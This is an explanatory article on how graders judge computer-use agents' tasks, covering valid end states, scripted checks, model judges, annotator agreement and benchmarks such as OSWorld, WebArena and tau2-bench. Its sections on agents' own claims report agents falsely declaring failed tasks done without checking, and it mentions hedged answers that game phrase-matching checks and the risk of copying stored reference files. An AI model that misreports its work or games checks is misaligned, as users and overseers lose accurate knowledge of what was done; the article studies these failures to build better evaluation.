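# Checking whether a computer-use task was completed when many end states are correct

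## What is being checked when an agent says a computer task is done?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating ordinary software through its user interface, looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. People ask such agents to tidy a spreadsheet, search for a hire car or change a browser setting. Measuring how good an agent is, or training a better one, also requires a grader, which decides whether each attempt worked. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code or another AI model. Graders make mistakes largely because most requests have more than one correct result. A grader can reject a correct result that its author didn't anticipate, or accept a result that doesn't satisfy the user.

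### One task from start to finish

In an example from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a spreadsheet has a column of names with repeats, and the user wants each name once in a second column, in the original order.

Before the agent starts, a control program restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a stored snapshot, copies the spreadsheet onto it and opens the file. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, then replies with an action, such as a click at specific screen coordinates or text to type. The control program performs the action and sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. One agent might type the names one by one, another might use the menu command that filters out duplicates, and a third might write a formula. The cycle stops when the agent outputs DONE, when it outputs FAIL to signal that the task is impossible,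 or when it runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments).

Commercial agents work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, uses the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The loop in the sample code ends when the model sends no further action, without itself checking whether the picture was saved. According to a comment in the code, the task is complete at that point.

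The agent's attempt, or trajectory, consists of the screenshots, the actions and any final answer. The end state is everything the attempt leaves in place, including files, settings, database records, open pages and the answer, if the user asked a question. The agent also claims that it has finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish this claim from the end state. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, in the names task, an agent could fill the column correctly, report success and never save the file. Whether that counts as failure depends partly on the test's author, because OSWorld's control program can save files itself before the check runs.

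OSWorld contains 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, covering office programs, a browser, email, image editing and jobs that span several programs, with scripts that inspect the result. WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 browser tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and it also scores the result regardless of the path the agent took. OSWorld scores should be reported with a date because the benchmark has changed. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the team repaired it in July 2025, and testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a different and harder test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 108 long tasks with many weighted checkpoints (separately scored conditions on the end state) instead of a single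 pass or fail.

### The kinds of grader

In human review, a person reads the record or opens the files and decides whether the task was done. A scripted check is ordinary code that inspects the end state or the answer, for example by reading the second column of the saved spreadsheet. A model judge is a language model, usually one that can read images, that takes the attempt as input and returns a verdict. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model judge scores one by one. Some checks combine these methods, for example by using a script for the file and a model judge for the wording of a reply.

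Most of the field would accept Anthropic's summary of the trade-offs. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they may reject valid results that don't match the expected pattern. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human judgments. Human experts set the standard and cost the most.

### Two sets of end states

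Let V be the set of valid end states, those that satisfy the instruction as a reasonable user would read it, and let A be the set that the grader accepts. For a perfect grader, A equals V. A grader produces a false negative when it rejects an end state in V, failing an agent that succeeded, and a false positive when it accepts an end state outside V, passing an agent that failed.

The easiest grader to build compares the agent's result with one stored reference solution. If the comparison is exact, A has only one member, however large V is. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for this, because they stored demonstrations and so penalised correct alternatives. Comparing end states instead of actions helps a good deal, since any route to the stored result passes, but a different, equally good result still fails.

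A script can have the same fault without storing a full solution. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI describes a task to find hire cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The check also requires a time of 12PM on both days, which is not in the instruction. If the site offers a time for every hour of the day, 24 × 24 = 576 combinations fit the instruction, but the check accepts only one.

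That ratio overstates the problem if noon is the form's default, because most agents will then leave it unchanged and pass. An agent that picks 9 a.m. fails even though its search is valid. The sizes of V and A are therefore a poor guide to a grader's error rate, which depends on how often real attempts end in states that belong to only one of the two sets. That frequency can change when a new agent has different habits.

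A loose check makes A too large. Another OSWorld task opens a spreadsheet at 260% magnification and asks the agent to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that the check tests only whether the magnification has gone down, so an unreadable 10% passes. Every sensible answer also passes, so the check produces no false negatives but allows many false positives.

A check can also be too loose because of what it leaves out. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to mark five unread invoice emails as read. The grader requires those five changes and forbids changes to any other message, so an agent that marks a sixth email fails. Without the second condition, A would include end states with any number of side effects, meaning changes the user did not ask for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that OSWorld's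 own functions do little to check for such damage.

This description needs adjusting for two kinds of task. The first kind restricts the method. One OSWorld task asks the agent to cut a clip from a video with GIMP, an image editor, but Xie and colleagues observed an agent using a command-line tool instead. A grader could not reliably catch that by inspecting only the clip, so for such tasks V and A have to contain whole attempts. The second kind is deliberately impossible. In OSWorld, 30 of the 369 tasks ask for things like a feature that the program lacks, and the right response is FAIL. For these tasks the grader checks the agent's claim, so an agent that gives up easily will pass even if it hasn't recognized that the task is impossible.

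### Counting the errors

Measuring a grader's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with more trusted ones on the same attempts, usually from people. The table illustrates this with invented counts for 100 attempts.

| Invented example | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempt truly succeeded | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempt truly failed | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

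- **Precision** is the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded: 30/36, or 83%.
- **Recall** is the share of true successes that the grader passed: 30/40, or 75%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of true failures that the grader passed: 6/60, or 10%.
- **False negative rate** is the share of true successes that the grader failed: 10/40, or 25%. It always equals one minus recall.

The same six false positives are 10% of the failures and 17% of the passes, and people often confuse the two figures. If the grader checked a weaker agent that succeeds 20 times in 100, and both its error rates stayed the same, it would pass 15 real successes and 8 failures, and its precision would drop to 65%. Precision therefore depends on the mix of good and bad attempts as well as on the grader.

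Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the grader and the truth agree on 84 of 100 attempts. A grader that passed 36% of attempts at random would agree with the truth in 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.528 of cases. Kappa is the gain over chance agreement divided by the largest possible gain: (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because a grader that failed every attempt in the table would still agree with the truth 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

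### Why the agent's own claim is not evidence

The simplest grader would pass every attempt that the agent calls a success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this would pass a failed attempt. The larger part of the study covers 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by agents from eight model families. Of these, 1,730 failed according to the database. In 45–48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent had told the customer that the job was done. Advani classified the closing messages using text patterns, and a human check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases.

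The figure was only 3% for telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer in those tasks can verify the state independently. Advani had only one such domain and 15 false claims to examine, and draws no causal conclusion. Models also differed widely, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model that tended to reason in writing that the action must have worked when it could have checked.

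The second part of the study does not require interpreting prose, because the agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field. These agents work by writing code in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. They recorded "success" for 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had such an entry, with a range of 67–89% across models. Advani had to leave out two other agent designs because all 2,602 of their entries were "success".

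These rates are shares of failed attempts, so they are the false positive rates of a grader that accepts the agent's claim of success. The share of all success claims that are false can be much lower. The tau2-bench agents succeeded 8,146 times, and if all of those attempts ended with a claim of success, the 616 false claims are about 7% of all such claims. The agents in both benchmarks work through tool calls or code, so the rates may not carry over to agents that operate a screen.

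For browser agents, Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites and scored them by the data stored on the server. On deliberately altered versions of the sites, six agents that read the page as text had failed in 54–85% of the runs they declared finished. For three agents that saw only screenshots, the range was 65–94%. The paper labels these figures false positive rates, but the denominator is the runs declared finished, so they are one minus precision and are not comparable with Advani's figures.

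This rate also doesn't represent everyday use, because in about one in six of the text-reading agents' runs on altered sites, the site returned a forged success response and changed nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent tested, passed 72.1% of the tasks on the normal sites and 44.5% on the altered ones. In one run, it submitted a product return, received the forged response and declared the job finished at step five without opening the order to check.

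Agents also claim success without checking the result when nothing has been forged. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that some screen-operating agents go through a plausible series of steps and announce success without checking the exported file or the saved state. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

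An agent's silence is no more reliable than its claim to be done. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025), a study of agents on Apple's macOS, also describes the opposite error, in which an agent completes the task, fails to notice and carries on. If an agent has filled the names column by step nine and keeps clicking, the end state may still be valid when it reaches the step limit, or the agent may have overwritten its correct work.

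## Why can one instruction have many correct end states?

A request in ordinary language specifies some features of the result and leaves the rest to the person or agent doing the work. Whoever writes the grader must decide which of the remaining features matter, usually before seeing any attempts. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes about two months of repairs to OSWorld, lists many tasks where the original grader accepted too narrow a range of results.

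### Where the alternatives come from

Sometimes the instruction leaves a choice open. One OSWorld task is to join two CSV files (plain-text tables, usually with column names in the first row), but the instruction doesn't specify how to handle the header rows. An agent could drop the second header or leave it in the middle of the combined table. XLANG Lab concluded that the grader should give full marks for any valid way of joining the files.

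A single word can also be ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a note to a slide, which could mean a comment, a text box or the speaker notes. One agent added a comment and failed because the check covers only the speaker notes. In another task, the instruction to make Times New Roman the default font could apply to the open document or to all future documents.

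Software can also store the same result in different ways. A cell that adds three numbers could contain =SUM(B2:B4) or =B2+B3+B4, and OSWorld's original checks rejected some equivalent formulas. *ScopeAct* (2026) found similar faults in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The phone's settings page displays 100% brightness for any stored value from 249 to 255, but the check accepts only 255. In a note-merging task, the check requires a filename without an extension, although the app adds .md by default. *ScopeAct* corrected five task templates in all. The corrections changed between 0 and 12 of each tested agent's 348 results, or at most 3.4%.

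Other differences are incidental. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line's spacing, but selecting them one at a time doesn't. The saved files therefore differ in a way few users would care about.

Words like "green" have no sharp boundary. Several OSWorld tasks ask for a purple, red or green background, and a light or dark shade would satisfy most people. Any script that checks the result has to set a cutoff on a continuous scale, and reasonable people would disagree about colours near it.

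In other tasks, several objects fit the description. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives the example of finding a Google Pixel phone on a classified-ads site and commenting with an offer. A rule written for one advertisement may reject an agent that finds a different but valid one. The number of correct end states grows quickly when the user wants more than one object. One OSWorld task requires the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen. If the district had ten machines, there would be 252 correct sets of five, before counting the different orders they could be listed in.

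Finally, an agent may find a way to do a task that the task's author thought impossible. OSWorld marked one task about changing the background of VS Code, a code editor, as infeasible because the built-in options don't allow it, but agents found that an extension does. The check therefore wrongly fails an agent that changes the background and wrongly passes one that gives up. Whether a task is feasible can be unclear even without a workaround. If a user asks to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is unavailable, the agent could reasonably report either that it succeeded or that the task is infeasible.

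These sources combine, so a task with five independent choices, each with two acceptable answers, has 2⁵ = 32 valid end states. Longer tasks probably contain more such choices, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Listing every valid result in advance is already difficult for short tasks. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the 2024 release and still collected about 300 reports of problems, though some of these concerned websites that had changed or started blocking agents.

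### Who decides which results are valid?

Someone has to decide which end states belong in V. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which introduces a model judge called the Universal Verifier, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" They imagine the person who gave the instruction examining the end state, and give most weight to that person's primary intent.

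Some of the hard cases that Rosset and colleagues discuss still require a lot of judgment. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table through Resy, a booking site, and the agent books it through OpenTable. They assume that the user mainly wants a table and is flexible about the site "unless otherwise stated". But naming Resy could count as stating otherwise, for example if the user has credit there. Under their more detailed rules, an agent passes if it meets an obstacle and gets the right result from another source, but silently switching sources counts as an error.

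They also expect most users to forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, which seems right for a shopper but wrong for someone reconciling accounts. If a user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is being held, it is unclear whether the answer may omit its secondary venue in Mexico City. The standard is strict about additions that cost the user something, so an agent fails if it buys the right product but adds a warranty the user didn't request.

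Other projects define success differently. *CUARewardBench* (2025) requires the final state to match the instruction, with no harmful changes that someone would have to fix. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately from success, so an attempt that buys the requested product and several irrelevant ones could still count as successful. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fails an answer that the agent didn't obtain or verify in the environment, even if the answer is correct.

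Two careful teams can therefore label the same attempt differently. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that Lù's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight of them. Different standards don't explain all eight rejections. In one case, the task was to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot, and the first annotator may have missed the error.

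### How often do people disagree about success?

Several projects asked two or more people to judge the same attempts independently. Lù and colleagues used six researchers who work on web agents, and the 89.3% agreement they report is for only one agent's attempts at WebArena. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had two to four graduate students review each of 931 phone attempts. Sun and colleagues used three annotators per attempt across web, phone, Ubuntu and Windows tasks. Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to judge web attempts, first alone and then while looking at the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of long desktop workflows, graduate students marked each rubric item as pass or fail.

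| Study | Attempts with several annotators | Agreement on success | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lù and colleagues | One agent on WebArena | 89.3% | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone attempts | 88.4% | Not given |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,128 attempts on four platforms | 83.3% | Not given |
| Rosset and colleagues, judging alone | 103 web attempts | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues, after seeing the model's verdict | The same 103 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
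| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 30% of the attempts by each of three desktop agents | 89.2–98.6% | 0.77–0.88 |

In Rosset and colleagues' study, agreement rose after the annotators saw the model's output, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell. The formula for kappa implies that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to 63%. Of the 34 verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure, which made chance agreement more likely.

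Those changed verdicts suggest that some disagreement comes from missed evidence. One annotator had credited an agent that searched for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions and applied all the right filters. With the model's help, the annotator then noticed a cheaper car still visible in the results. Closer reading would fix mistakes like that. A confident written verdict may also have persuaded some people who had been right the first time.

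Clear instructions don't remove disagreement either. Before running any agents, Sun and colleagues had annotators screen each other's instructions and remove ambiguous ones, but the three annotators still disagreed on 25% of the attempts. The high agreement in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* could mean that written criteria help, but it could also be due to that study's different tasks and agents.

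Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any grader can appear. Suppose each attempt has a right verdict, and two annotators each reach it independently with probability q. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 89.3% implies a q of about 0.94, and 79.6% implies about 0.88, so a perfect grader would match one annotator's verdicts only about 94% or 88% of the time. If annotators tend to overlook the same screenshot, q is lower than this calculation suggests.

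A grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, as Rosset and colleagues report for theirs, could therefore still make about as many mistakes as one careful person. For attempts with no right verdict, such as the Resy booking, the grader's accuracy depends on whose standard the labels follow.

Researchers can get more trustworthy labels by combining opinions, but how they resolve disagreements matters. The annotators in Lù's and Wang's teams discussed disagreements until they agreed on a label, while Sun's team sent split cases to two senior reviewers. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which re-examines verdicts from OSWorld's scripts, keeps the script's verdict whenever two annotators disagree, so it always counts the script as correct on disputed attempts. Sun and colleagues also discarded 109 attempts with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label.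 That makes the labels cleaner, but graders may look better on the remaining 1,019 attempts than they would on the full set.

### Narrowing the task

A test's author can rewrite the instruction so that fewer results are valid, instead of building a grader that recognises every valid result. XLANG Lab added exact file paths, file formats, measurements and limits on which tools the agent may use. One revised instruction requires a .png file made using only GIMP's built-in features, which rules out other formats and workarounds. XLANG Lab describes this as a last resort and says that it mostly changed the checks, for example by adding more reference solutions. But Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update had affected most task instructions, and that about another 10% had changed since then.

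*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the customer-service test tau2-bench, took narrowing furthest. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that covers the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. The agent has to learn these through conversation and follow the company's written policy.

The authors wrote each hidden instruction so that only one final database was possible. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one on each run, and the final databases would differ. To find such gaps, they drafted an instruction, ran an agent, read the record and tightened the wording, repeating this until they found no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes.

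One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions, but may be able to do only one of the two. The choice is fixed in advance because, in the hidden instruction, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The customer also wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to a particular credit card, and its messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". In the earlier notation, V contains only one database state, so an exact comparison with a stored result won't reject a correct one.

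Yao and colleagues write tasks slowly and carefully so that grading can be fast and objective. They acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee good work, since an agent might break the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

If a check accepts only one result, that result also has to be right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench task in which the customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708, but it failed because the check looked for "1628".

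A simulated user can also make a vague first request and supply details only when the agent asks. This exchange is closer to how people work with an assistant, and it tests whether the agent recognises that something is missing. *AmbiBench* (2026) compares phone agents on instructions of varying clarity. One agent that couldn't ask questions succeeded on 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and on none with ambiguous ones. Another agent, which had weaker basic skills but could ask questions, succeeded on 26.2% of tasks with incomplete instructions. *iPrefBench* (2026) adds a record of the user's past behaviour so it can penalise questions the agent could have answered itself.

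The drawback is another model whose behaviour affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real people.

An author can also remove the task. Sun and colleagues wrote roughly 1,500 instructions and kept about 800, discarding those that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, or that didn't fit the software. *MultiVerse* (2026) instead restricts the grading criteria. Its reviewers allow a criterion only if the instruction strictly implies it, and a criterion may not assume one way of working or require formatting that nobody requested.

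Narrowing the instructions makes a test less realistic, because people don't usually specify file paths and formats when they ask for help. Epoch AI considers somewhat ambiguous requests realistic and thinks a good assistant should be able to make a sensible guess. A test with fully specified instructions can't measure that ability. If the instructions are vague and the grader is strict, the score combines that ability with the ability to operate software.

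### How much does ambiguity affect OSWorld scores?

Epoch AI's reviewers found many OSWorld instructions ambiguous at first sight, though a reasonable guess often matched the expected result. Working out the intent sometimes seemed by far the hardest part of the task. One instruction asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. The reviewers noticed that the better someone knew the conventions for a type of document, the less often they found an instruction too ambiguous to complete.

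The reviewers also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, a rate they describe as similar to that of many other benchmarks. One task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they couldn't identify, and another has a stored answer of 24.93 where they calculated 25.27. They didn't directly estimate how many tasks are ambiguous, but noted that people completed 72% of the original tasks, which suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28%. The true share could be higher, because people may have completed some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly what was meant.

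Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect in April 2026. They gave GPT-5 each of 361 OSWorld instructions with the code that checks the result, and asked it to add, with minimal rewriting, whatever the check required but the instruction omitted. They ran three agents three times on both versions. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries, either telling the agent only that it had failed or adding feedback from a simulated user with access to the check.

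| Average success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Clarified instruction | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

The share of tasks an agent completed on all three runs also rose with clarified instructions, from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. Kimi's change was not statistically significant. Clarification also shrank the gap in average success between the GPT-5 and Claude agents from 12.6 points to 5.0, so more than half of the original gap may have reflected how well each agent guessed what the check required. In the retries, specific feedback added between 4 and 10 points beyond the benefit of trying again.

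These gains probably overstate the effect of ambiguity, because the rewriting model had access to the check. One instruction asks the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun's Google Scholar details to a table. The clarified version included the address of his profile page, which removed the need to search as well as the ambiguity, and success rose from 0% to 100%. After a review for faulty rewrites, 25 were corrected by hand. Of these, 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial, one of them by giving the address of the page the agent was supposed to find.

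In other cases, the clarified instruction or the feedback copied a mistake in the check. In one task, the user wants to turn off the setting "Dim screen when inactive". An agent did so but failed, because the check examines a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then told the agent to change that setting, and the agent passed. In the Shenzhen task, the user asks for five addresses, but the check accepts only a document with exactly three entries. The clarified instruction therefore asked for three, and success rose from none of three runs to all three.

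## How does a script check the final state of a computer?

A scripted check first collects evidence from the machine the agent used, then compares that evidence with what its author expected.

### From the agent's last action to a score

In OSWorld, every task has a configuration file that lists what the control program should do once the agent stops. One such file, available on Hugging Face, is for a task involving a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The control program brings the document's window to the front, waits half a second, presses Ctrl+S and waits another half second. The function check_tabstops then compares the agent's document with a reference document stored online.

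The pauses give the word processor time to respond. Scale AI's *Desktop Verifiers*, the developer documentation for a similar system, recommends waiting half a second to a second between commands and warns that many programs don't save automatically. Saving by keystroke can still fail, because Ctrl+S may have no effect if the agent left a dialog box open. The script will then read the old version of the file.

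Xie and colleagues divide the rest of the code into getters, which fetch evidence, and evaluators, which turn it into a score. A getter might copy a spreadsheet out of the virtual machine or read the browser's cookies to check whether Amazon's are gone. It might also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that software provides for screen readers.

Some correct answers change over time, such as a researcher's citation count. For these, the getter looks up the value at the time of the check. OSWorld's user guide describes a similar case, in which the result is a PDF of a page from Lilian Weng's blog. The check makes its own PDF from the same address, and the task file lists the chance of the page changing as "medium".

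OSWorld's evaluator returns 0, 1 or a fraction, and the published averages include the fractions, so an OSWorld score is not quite the share of tasks completed. In the original results, for example, GPT-4 scored 3.58% on the 117 office tasks when it worked from the accessibility tree, which comes to 4.19 tasks. Nine annotators wrote 134 different evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task on average writing and examining the check.

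### Checks on a website

WebArena has three ways to compare an answer with a stored one. The strictest, exact_match, requires the stored answer and nothing else, such as "Samantha Jones" for the customer with the most cancellations. The second, must_include, checks whether the answer contains the stored text. Zhou and colleagues use it when the agent must find a customer's name and email address, since the wording around them doesn't matter. The third, fuzzy_match, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, so "2h58min" can match "2 hour 58 minutes".

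That third comparison uses a small model judge inside a scripted check, and its verdicts may depend on which model is used. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more laborious browser tasks, follows the same protocol but uses GPT-4o as the judge.

For tasks that open a page or change a site, the script inspects the address and elements of the page. One task is to ask on a forum "whether I need a car in NYC". The script finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and that the text of a particular page element contains "a car in NYC". A post saying "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass, but "Do I need a car if I live in New York?" would fail.

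Searching for a phrase also lets an agent hedge. If it answered the customer question by listing every customer in the shop, must_include would find the right name and address. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on several versions of the same sites, adds a must_exclude function for text that must not appear. It also adds functions for checking numbers and lists, and the list function can require a particular order or ignore it.

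A check that reads page elements can break when a site is redesigned. Epoch AI found that the script for one OSWorld task, about hotels on TripAdvisor, looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so every agent would fail if TripAdvisor rearranged the page. XLANG Lab changed some of its web checks to read fields in the URL instead of the page's structure, and added a function that accepts approximately equal URLs.

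### Ways to accept more than one result

The most direct fix is to store several reference solutions and pass an attempt that matches any of them. For the document with two double-spaced paragraphs, two references are enough, one where the empty line between the paragraphs is also double-spaced and one where it isn't. This works if there are few alternatives and the task's author knows them all. If the references are stored online, an agent with internet access could find the expected file and copy it. Epoch AI points out this risk but knows of no case where it happened.

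A script can also normalise both results, or convert them to a common form, before comparing them. XLANG Lab's repaired checks ignore a "$" in a currency cell, convert between units such as centimetres and pixels, and can accept a typed number where the reference has a formula. The drawback of accepting a typed total is that it won't update when someone changes the figures above it, as a formula would.

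*WebArena Verified* (El hattami and colleagues, 2025), a re-audit of every WebArena task, relies heavily on normalisation. It replaces phrase matching with comparisons that depend on the type of value, such as a date, a price or a web address. The project's documentation, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* from the software company ServiceNow, gives an example in which an agent was asked for monthly order counts from January to May 2023. The agent returned "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May" with a count for each. The script converted the months to full lower-case names and the counts to decimal numbers, then required an exact match with the stored list. On the one agent tested, the revised benchmark produced about 11% fewer false negatives.

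The agent has to return its answer in named fields so that a script can check it. One field records whether the agent retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, and another gives a status code such as NOT_FOUND_ERROR. According to ServiceNow, these fields also remove a false positive, in which an agent could pass the original check by opening the page with the requested data but never reporting the data.

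The project also removed fuzzy_match and had to narrow tasks as a result. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a task that originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A script can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to recognise a criticism. Complaints in four-star reviews also no longer matter.

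Normalisation can also remove a difference that matters. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, describes an agent that was supposed to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The result looked correct to the user, and the only error was in the type of a stored field. The software might, for example, expect the logical value false and treat the text "false" differently. Converting the two values to the same form before comparing them would hide that error, so a conversion that is harmless in a written answer may be wrong for a stored setting.

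XLANG Lab added acceptable ranges for colours, and Scale AI lists a function that measures how far a slide's background colour is from a target. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so pure green is (0, 255, 0). The standard web colour light green is (144, 238, 144), at a straight-line distance of √(144² + 17² + 144²) ≈ 204 from pure green. Teal, a blue-green, is (0, 128, 128), at a distance of about 180. Any cutoff on this distance that accepts light green therefore also accepts teal, which many people wouldn't call green. Requiring green to be clearly the largest of the three amounts would separate the two.

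Images need a looser comparison because two programs rarely export identical pixels. XLANG Lab compares images taken from PDFs using perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code based on its broad visual pattern. Similar-looking images get similar codes, so the method ignores slight differences in rendering, but it may also miss a changed digit in a page of small text.

The script's author must also decide how to combine partial scores. XLANG Lab changed its check for e-books from multiplying similarity scores to averaging them. Averaging treats small differences more fairly, but it also penalizes a serious omission less. If ten parts of a book are each 90% similar to the reference, the product is 0.35 and the average is 0.90. If nine parts are perfect and the tenth is missing, the product is 0 and the average is still 0.90.

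A script can also test properties of the result without comparing it with a reference. Scale AI's list of functions includes both approaches for Python programs. One function compares the agent's code with a stored file, and another runs tests on the code and accepts any program that passes, however it is written. For a request to darken a picture, the list has a function that checks that the image is darker and still structurally similar to the original. Without the similarity check, a completely black image would pass.

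### Eight ways to join two files

The CSV task shows how the choice between references and properties plays out. Suppose that files A and B have the same columns, and the user wants them combined. Either file can come first, and the second header row can stay or go, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 acceptable files. If the file may also end with or without a newline character, there are eight. A simple checker could build every accepted file:

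```
accepted = []
for files in [[A, B], [B, A]]:
    for headers in [1, 2]:
        for final_newline in [yes, no]:
            accepted.add(join(files, headers, final_newline))

pass if result is in accepted
```

Each independent choice multiplies the length of the list. With three input files, there are six orders, four ways to keep or drop the two later headers and two possible endings, so the list has 48 entries. With four input files, it has 384. A program can easily generate these lists, but it is harder for the author to think of every choice. For example, some programs put quotation marks around text values or use a different character to end each line, and the code above would reject their output.

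A property check reads the file as a table and tests its contents:

```
rows = parse(result)        # keep every value as text
data = rows without any copies of the header

pass if the first row is the header
    and count_each(data) == count_each(A.data + B.data)
```

Here count_each records how many times each complete row occurs. Parsing the file removes differences in quotation marks, line endings and the final newline, and counting rows ignores which file came first. The code stays the same length however many end states are correct. Comparing complete rows also catches a name paired with the wrong phone number, because neither input file contains that row.

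Small details of this code still affect the verdict. If a row appears in both input files, it should appear twice in the result, so a check that only tested whether each row was present would pass an agent that had removed duplicates. If the parser converted text to numbers, it would read the postcode 02134 as 2134, and the check would pass a file that had lost the leading zero.

The property check also accepts some wrong results. It doesn't test the order of the rows, so an agent could shuffle them and pass. If A has three rows and B has two, all different, the check accepts 5! = 120 orders, although placing one file after the other gives only two. The user might not mind a changed order in a list of contacts, but it could make a conversation log or a ranking useless. An agent might well change the order by sorting the combined table. The check also accepts a file with 50 copies of the header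 scattered through it.

Combining the two methods avoids most of these problems. The script can parse the file, allow at most one extra header where the second file begins, and then require the data to equal either A followed by B or B followed by A. Parsing removes the incidental differences, so the script's author has to list only the two orders.

### Comparing the state before and after

This stricter checker reads only the combined file, so it would still pass an agent that joined the files correctly and then deleted both originals. To catch unrequested changes, a script has to inspect more of the machine and compare it with a record of its state before the task.

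A script can check the final state more easily when it is stored in a database. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, keeps the data for its nine simulated apps in 101 database tables. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains agents on AppWorld, the benchmark checks the final database against several hand-written assertions, each a condition that must hold if the agent did the task correctly. An assertion can catch an unwanted change only if it covers the affected data.

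*Agent-Diff* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents work through business software's programming interfaces. Its script saves the state of the database before and after the attempt, then compares the two states to list every record the agent added, deleted or updated. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. Any change not covered by an assertion counts as a side effect and reduces the task's score to zero.

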